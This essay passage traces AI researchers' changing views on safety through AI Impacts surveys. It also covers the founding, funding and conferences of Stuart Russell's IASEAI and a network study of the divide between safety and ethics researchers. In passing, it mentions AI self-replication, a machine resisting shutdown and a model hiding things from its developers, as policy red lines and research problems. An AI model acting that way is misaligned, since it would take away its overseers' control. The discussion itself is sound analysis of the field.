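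The sample also changed because new researchers had entered the field. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so about half had started after the 2016 survey. Opinion may have shifted because these newer researchers arrived with different views, while established researchers kept theirs. In 2022 AI Impacts also contacted the people who had answered in 2016, which is the right way to check whether individuals had changed their minds. This matters for assessing Russell's influence, since he set out to persuade his colleagues but may have mostly reached their students.

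Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey added four venues, including AAAI and IJCAI, where Russell's reputation was strongest. In the comparisons they made, people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML answered much like other respondents, so the extra venues probably had little effect on the results.

### After ChatGPT

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, AI researchers moved their forecast for human-level machines from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released in that period, and public warnings about AI followed in spring 2023. The share of researchers who wanted more safety research barely changed, rising from 69% to 70%.

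Support for Russell's argument even slipped a little. The share of respondents who put his problem among the most important in the field fell from 21% to 13%, but the share who dismissed it altogether also fell, from 18% to 14%, so more gave answers in between. The average probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome dropped from 14% to 9%, its 2016 level. These results are evidence against the view that language models frightened computer scientists in general into caring about safety, as they frightened Hinton and Bengio.

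Researchers may have come to want more safety research even though the share asking for more stayed at 70%. AI Impacts asked whether safety should have more priority than it has now, and the current level changes from year to year. Open Philanthropy alone spent about twelve times as much on technical safety in 2021 as in 2016. If researchers had wanted some fixed amount of safety research, the share asking for more should have fallen as the field grew. However, it's doubtful that many respondents knew how much safety research there was.

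A related question from AI Impacts gives some indication of researchers' views in December 2024. It asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports that the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling of the median may overstate the change, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

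Later studies suggest more alarm, but they questioned different people. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38% said faster. The two figures don't show a trend, because favouring a slowdown or halt is different from feeling most optimistic about slower progress. Opinion may still have moved a long way in those three years, which included several serious incidents.

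Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Interviews are good for learning people's reasons, but 25 researchers can't represent a field of tens of thousands. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts, who qualified through work on AI governance, safety or risk. Their opinions may be better informed than the average NeurIPS author's, but they don't show when computer scientists' views changed, because these experts already accepted safety as a serious subject.

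### Approving of safety and working on it

In the summer of 2022, 69% of respondents to an AI Impacts survey said society should do more safety research, which then made up less than 1% of papers at the large conferences. Respondents could say this without committing to anything, and AI Impacts didn't ask whether they would change their own research subject, supervise a thesis on safety or vote to hire someone who worked on it.

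The closest question asked how valuable it is to work on Russell's problem today. Even in 2023, only 31% of respondents thought this more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* found that researchers in 2019 were on average only moderately familiar with AI safety as a concept, so many of the 68% who endorsed safety research knew little about it.

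Of the researchers surveyed in 2023, 55% also said that concerns about AI's future risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. In the 2016 survey, 11 of the 74 people who described these misunderstandings mentioned the belief that AI will control humans or come into conflict with them. A researcher could attribute concerns about AI to such misunderstandings and still want more work on interpretability.

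This helps explain why the surveys seem to contradict the professors who remember alignment as a fringe subject. Krueger and Duvenaud described what colleagues would say to each other or on a hiring committee, while AI Impacts asked researchers in private. Most researchers may have thought safety deserved more attention but expected their colleagues to laugh at them for saying so.

Language models may therefore have changed fewer researchers' minds about safety than the story of 2023 suggests. Many researchers already approved of the work, and the models made possible experiments that a student could finish before a deadline. Russell may have helped to create this approval, since it grew while he was the best-known computer scientist arguing for safety research. But for most of those years, the approval led to very few papers.

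## The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

By 2024 most AI researchers approved of safety research, but the people who did it had no learned society. Russell now leads an attempt to create one, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit based in Paris. It aims to bring together people who study the harms AI already does and people who worry about losing control of it.

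### Founding, officers and money

IASEAI grew out of the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. Progress towards international cooperation on AI stalled after the summit, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian body that has since joined the association. In May 2024 Russell began chairing a steering committee charged with creating a "global civil-society voice" for safe and ethical AI, and IASEAI became a non-profit corporation that November. Civil society usually means charities, campaigners and others outside government and business, so IASEAI began with a wider purpose than most scientific societies.

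Russell is IASEAI's president, and Mark Nitzberg is its interim executive director. Nitzberg has also been CHAI's executive director since February 2017, so the same two people run the Berkeley centre and the international association. The Org's *Mark Nitzberg* dates his IASEAI post to October 2024, a month before the association was incorporated, and *Mark Nitzberg*, a profile on FAR.AI's website, lists both his titles. Both of the association's top posts were still provisional in January 2026, more than a year after its founding, when Russell's title at its first question-and-answer webinar for members was "President pro tempore".

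A council develops IASEAI's policies and advises on its work in community, research, policy and education. Berkeley is much less prominent on the council. Its community committee includes Helen McElhinney, director of CDAC Network; Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face; Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute; and Francesca Rossi of IBM, a former AAAI president.

Much of the association's money came from the outside community that had funded Russell's earlier projects. Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) records a grant of $1,850,000 for general support, published five days before the association's first conference. Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) records another $1,950,000, published in July 2026. The two grants total $3.8 million, about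 two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy gave to launch CHAI. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an outsider's summary of the January webinar, IASEAI accepts no corporate gifts and is run entirely by volunteers. Refusing corporate money keeps it independent of the companies it wants governments to regulate, but it still depends on an institute that campaigns on the same questions and whose president, Max Tegmark, spoke at IASEAI's first conference.

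### Two days at the OECD

The first conference took place on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Admission was free, but Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* says people needed an invitation, which they could request by sending a statement of interest or proposing a talk or poster. The OECD also streamed the conference online, and CDAC Network's figure of "thousands of participants" probably includes people who watched the stream.

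ICT4Peace, which took part, named ten main speakers, of whom only Russell and Anca Dragan belonged to CHAI. The others were Hinton; Bengio; Tegmark; the economist Joseph Stiglitz; the journalist Maria Ressa; the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill; Kate Crawford, who spoke about sustainability; and Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist (not Melanie Mitchell, who criticised *Human Compatible*). Five of the ten would not normally speak at a technical AI conference, so Russell was evidently trying to reach beyond his own colleagues.

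The safety and ethics speakers reached similar conclusions on at least one question. SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), an attendee's account, described a debate over "tool AI", systems that help people with limited tasks under close control. Bengio and Tegmark preferred such tools to the pursuit of artificial general intelligence. Mitchell held that "Fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed." The account gets some speakers' affiliations wrong, so it is more reliable on the themes than on the details.

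Stiglitz disagreed with the premise of Russell's agenda. He argued that a company pursuing its own interest often makes society worse off, so the AI it builds is unlikely to serve society either. He thought regulation could help but would always be imperfect, and he concluded that "Getting alignment is essentially impossible." Russell also blames badly chosen objectives, but he means the machine's objectives, which computer scientists can work on. If Stiglitz is right, a company could solve every assistance game and still choose to build a different kind of AI.

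Some of the programme was ordinary technical research. Evi Micha gave a talk about the reward models that companies use to train chatbots. A standard formula for predicting which of two answers people will prefer, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, gives each answer a positive score:

probability that people prefer A to B = score of A ÷ (score of A + score of B)

If the model gives option A a score of 3 and option B a score of 1, it predicts that people will prefer A 75% of the time. The prediction is the same whether each person picks A three times in four or three people in four always pick A, although people disagree with each other only in the second case. Micha treated this as a problem of combining votes. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*, she showed that the model violates basic principles for combining preferences, and she proposed new rules.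 Russell's agenda has always faced a similar question of how a machine should serve many people who want different things.

The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public. IASEAI asked them to recognise how significant recent advances in AI are and to prevent AI from disrupting institutions and society. It also called for more public funding for research, international cooperation and binding safety standards. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, a University of Toronto centre with Hinton on its advisory board, described the statement as derived from the research and discussions at the conference. But the meeting lasted two days, so its organisers must have settled at least some of the points before they heard the talks.

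IASEAI chose the date so that its call would come just before the Paris AI Action Summit, where governments met on 10 and 11 February. The timing did not help much, as the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's pledges, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could "strangle" the technology. Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), written by an attendee from a group that wanted more regulation, said that the conference had "primarily convened those already committed to AI safety" and argued that the debate had to include sceptics. An ally had little reason to invent this criticism. Since most of those present were already committed, the famous speakers are weak evidence that the conference won new converts.

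### What a society can do that a workshop can't

By 2025 researchers could present safety work at many workshops and in the main tracks of the large conferences. Workshop organisers usually disperse afterwards, whereas a learned society can keep a publication record, give awards, admit members, and speak for them in public year after year.

IASEAI has made the most progress on publication. Its second conference, held from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO House in Paris, drew more than 800 researchers and experts from 65 countries, according to The Gentle Light's *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance*. IASEAI arranged for AAAI Press to format the accepted papers uniformly, collect a copyright agreement from each paper's contact author, and give each paper a DOI, a permanent identifier for citation. The papers appeared in July 2026, and AAAI hosts the online proceedings,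 which list 58 items.

The papers cover a wide range of topics. One compares how much people want robots to take over a task with how long they spend on the task and how it affects their well-being. Another uses several language-model agents to check whether a model is about to reveal private information. Neither is about a machine that is uncertain of its objective. Fifty-eight papers is also few compared with the 1,282 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences in 2025.

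IASEAI doesn't appear to have published its 2026 submission count or acceptance rate, which matter more to a hiring committee than attendance. Being one of the 58 accepted papers would be much stronger evidence of quality if there were 500 submissions than if there were 80. Even when a new conference is selective, professors in other fields need several years to learn how to judge a paper published there.

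AAAI Press published IASEAI's papers even though AAAI's 2009 panel had doubted the danger that Russell later warned of. The press also publishes proceedings for other organisations' meetings, so its publication of the papers mainly shows that IASEAI meets ordinary publishing standards.

IASEAI doesn't appear to have announced a third conference, though the July 2026 grant gives it money to plan one.

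Of all its activities, the association has furthest to go with its awards, because an award is only as valuable as the reputation of whoever gives it. AAAI's 2025 prize to Russell carried weight with computer scientists because AAAI also honours people who work on logic, planning and robotics. An award from a safety association to a safety researcher carries much less weight with the rest of computer science. For now, a young researcher would probably gain more from a best-paper award at NeurIPS.

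Membership has grown quickly. CDAC Network puts the total at more than 2,000 members, and Stellar Moments counted 136 affiliated organisations by January 2026. The affiliates include ethicists as well as safety researchers. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, for example, announced that it had joined. These figures show wide interest, but joining is easier than changing what one researches, as the 8,000 signatures on the 2015 letter showed.

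Having members would also let IASEAI set rules for them, unlike a workshop. The association has considered a binding principle on lethal autonomous weapons, modelled on the American Medical Association's rule that doctors must not take part in executions. Doctors need a licence to practise and broadly agree on what their profession forbids, but nobody needs a licence to train a neural network. An IASEAI member who broke the principle would lose their membership and perhaps some colleagues' goodwill, but could keep working in the field. The rule could still help an engineer who wanted a reason to refuse a weapons project.

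The association has a well-established public voice for its age, largely because Russell already had one. CHAI's progress report by Russell and his staff listed more than a dozen dated meetings and talks with governments and legislators between January and May 2023, before IASEAI existed. He now does the same work under the association's name. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) covers a session in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, four days before the second conference, where he spoke for IASEAI and argued that countries must act together because AI's harms cross borders. As IASEAI's president, he also signed a declaration to governments published by The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. Its signatories "reject claims that governments cannot or should not regulate AI". IASEAI is also seeking a formal link with ISO,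 the body that sets international technical standards, and accreditation with the UN and UNESCO, which would give it a standing that doesn't depend on Russell.

### Scholarship and advocacy

IASEAI issued its call to action 17 months before its first volume of reviewed papers. A scientific society would more usually publish research for some years and then draw recommendations from it. At the January 2026 webinar, policy was also the part of the association's programme with the most specific demands. The council had cut about 50 proposals down to a shorter list of goals, and those on policy included:

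- a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine
- privacy for people's conversations with AI systems
- limits on lethal autonomous weapons
- "red lines" for behaviour such as self-replication or advising on biological weapons, with proof of compliance before release
- rules to stop AI systems from making children emotionally dependent on them

Russell wants companies to prove that a system stays within the red lines before they release it. The usual alternative is to fine a company after something goes wrong, which doesn't help if the harm is irreversible. The acceptable risk would depend on the harm. He suggested that a machine might be allowed to impersonate a person once a month, but that the chance of human extinction should be perhaps one in 100 million a year. Companies answer that they can't calculate such risks. Russell compared them to an aviation industry that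 breeds giant birds to carry passengers and can't promise that the birds won't eat them. He accepts that nobody can calculate the risks of language models, because nobody understands how they work, but he thinks this is a reason to build something else.

He also wants companies to be legally liable for harm. They would then need insurance, and insurers would demand safety procedures before covering them. This is roughly how American insurers came to found Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. His most technical proposal is for computer chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof of certain safety properties. He argued that criminals can copy software for free but can't easily build a chip factory.

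These positions are arguable, and some have research behind them, but a computer scientist could do good safety research and still oppose liability or locked chips. If IASEAI makes such policies its official view, it may put off the people whose membership would show that safety had become an ordinary subject. The 2025 conference had the same problem, judging by the Center for AI Policy's complaint.

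The association's mission, to "ensure that AI systems are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically", reflects some of the beneficial AI agenda. Most researchers who test language models don't expect guarantees and would settle for finding more of the faults. *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, a description by its partner Purdue University, omits the word "guaranteed" from the mission. Russell's priority for the research programme is mathematics that can support guarantees, above all a formal way of specifying what users want. So far, the reviewed papers cover a much wider range of topics.

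Learned societies have always done some advocacy. An AAAI panel wanted to reassure the public in 2009, and doctors' associations lobby constantly. Usually, though, their members already had a profession and a body of research before their leaders spoke for them. IASEAI began with public advocacy and is now adding scholarship. It is still mainly an advocacy group that runs a small, respectable conference, though a few more volumes of proceedings could change that.

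### Joining safety and ethics

Russell and his colleagues were trying to connect AI safety and AI ethics before IASEAI existed, and before ChatGPT. In autumn 2022 CHAI ran two workshops. One, held online from 22 September, was on the ethical design of AI. The other, CHAI's first government-funded workshop, brought 51 people to Berkeley from 7 to 9 October to discuss provably safe and beneficial AI, with money from the National Science Foundation. Russell and his staff described the two as complementary, because people in the ethics workshop would work out principles, human-centred designs and forms of governance, and those in the Berkeley workshop would make it possible to build systems that followed them.

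That division of labour is sensible if ethics mainly supplies requirements for engineers, but many researchers in AI ethics think it does more. They trace harm to institutions that build old inequalities into new software, and would ask who decided to build the system and whose values its objective represents. Changing the objective doesn't resolve their objections, because some of them would prefer that nobody built the system.

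*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, published in IASEAI's 2026 proceedings, describes the main dispute between AI safety and ethics researchers. Critics of safety research make what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that devoting limited money, talent and attention to unlikely catastrophes leaves less for the harms that marginalised communities suffer now. The result, in their view, is "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until speculative dangers have been dealt with. Engineers, meanwhile, complain that ethicists' recommendations, such as calls for "justice" or "inclusivity", are hard to translate into specific changes to a model.

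The argument that AI safety distracts from AI ethics depends on whether the two draw on the same resources. In publishing, safety has not visibly crowded ethics out, since ethics kept its share of conference papers while safety's rose. A donor who funds safety because he fears human extinction would probably not have funded research on biased hiring software instead. The critics have a stronger case on public money, because a government that sets up an AI safety institute could have spent the same budget on enforcing discrimination law. Ministers also have limited time for AI. Nobody has measured that kind of displacement well, and paper counts can't show it.

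### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation by looking at who writes papers with whom. They started from their collection of 6,442 safety and ethics papers, and scored each one:

score = safety terms ÷ (safety terms + ethics terms)

A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. A paper counts as purely about safety only if it scores 1, and as purely about ethics only if it scores 0. The researchers scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out the 78% of authors who had only one paper in the collection. In a second network, they linked papers that shared an author.

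Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join two of the same kind.

| Measure | Links between authors | Links between papers |
|---|---|---|
| All links that stay on one side | 83.1% | 71.2% |
| Safety links that stay within safety | 73.5% | 46.5% |
| Ethics links that stay within ethics | 68.2% | 61.6% |
| All links that stay on one side, without the 400 best-connected authors | 90.7% | 74.7% |

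The overall figure for authors is higher than the figure for either group because a link between the groups counts against both of them but only once in the total. The three percentages imply that of every 100 links between authors, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each. If the same people had chosen their partners at random, about 51 links would have joined authors from the same group. Roytburg and Miller generated 1,000 randomised versions of the network for each test and found that chance was very unlikely to produce the separation they saw (p well below 0.01).

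A small group of authors connects safety and ethics research. Without the 400 best-connected authors, the share of links that run between the two fields falls from about 17% to 9%. Just 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of these links. The papers look less divided than the people for the same reason, since someone with five safety papers and five ethics papers creates 25 links between the fields and only 20 within them.

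The 83.1% probably overstates the divide, though. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328 were mixed, just over half, and the rest were pure safety or pure ethics authors. The published percentages match, to the decimal place, a network with only two kinds of author, so Roytburg and Miller must have either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each one to the nearer side. If they dropped them, they excluded most of the people who work on both subjects before measuring the divide.

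Roytburg and Miller define safety so broadly that some of the distance is between people who study fairness and people who study topics such as image classifiers that fail in fog. These two groups may have no quarrel, just no reason to meet. A comparison with two other branches of AI, such as robotics and language processing, would help show whether 83% is unusual. However, the study may also understate the distance, because it left out preprints and so most of what the outside safety community posts on its own forums. That community is probably the part of the field furthest from ethics.

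They wrote the paper for a conference that aims to close this gap, so their audience would welcome proof that the gap exists. They have published their code and filtered data, so anyone can repeat the analysis and treat the mixed authors differently.

One way to bring AI safety and AI ethics together is to start from problems they share. Both fields want people to be able to understand AI systems, which safety researchers call interpretability and ethicists call transparency. Both also want people to be able to supervise these systems, which safety researchers call scalable oversight and ethicists call accountability. But a shared problem may need two different solutions. A safety researcher studying a network wants to know whether it is hiding something from its developers, and can use a diagram that only specialists understand. Someone refused a loan by the same network wants a reason she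 could contest in court. Other problems hardly overlap, such as preventing a machine from resisting shutdown and compensating people who have already lost a job or a home to a faulty program.

IASEAI has done better at bringing AI ethics and AI safety researchers to the same events than at getting them to work together. The policy goals reported from its webinar mostly concern harms that already exist or soon could, which makes it hard to accuse the association of caring only about extinction. They did not include discrimination, the subject that led to the first AI ethics conference. At the 2026 conference, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*, one session covered human rights, democratic values and AI governance. But ethicists and safety engineers can speak at the same conference for years without writing a paper together. Repeating the network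 study around 2028, with IASEAI's members marked, would show whether they had started to do so.

### A result more than a cause

IASEAI probably came too late to be much of a cause of academic acceptance. MIT had hired Hadfield-Menell by 2020. Most AI researchers already wanted more safety research by 2022, and safety's share of conference papers jumped in 2024, when the association was a steering committee for half the year. The first AAAI conference with a special track on alignment opened on 25 February 2025, less than three weeks after IASEAI's first meeting, but AAAI had called for those papers months earlier, before the association legally existed. Zico Kolter, one of that conference's programme chairs, spoke on IASEAI's closing panel in Paris, but he had been working on the safety of language models since at least 2023.

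IASEAI is better explained by all three proposed causes together than by any one of them. The founders' disappointment with the Bletchley summit prompted the association, and that summit followed the alarm over ChatGPT and GPT-4 and would probably not have happened without language models. Russell chaired the committee, and his centre's director ran the office. Without him, the association would have needed another president whom economists, UN officials and machine-learning researchers would all come to hear. The Future of Life Institute supplied at least $3.8 million.

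IASEAI's existence can also be read as a sign that academic computer science hasn't fully accepted safety research. In 2020 CHAI was sending its papers to general conferences to avoid a separate safety community, but six years later its director presides over a separate conference for safety and ethics. Fairness researchers also moved from a workshop to their own conference, and they continued to publish at NeurIPS and ICML. IASEAI would isolate safety research more if researchers began sending it their best work instead, but that is unlikely to happen soon, since its first proceedings had only 58 papers.
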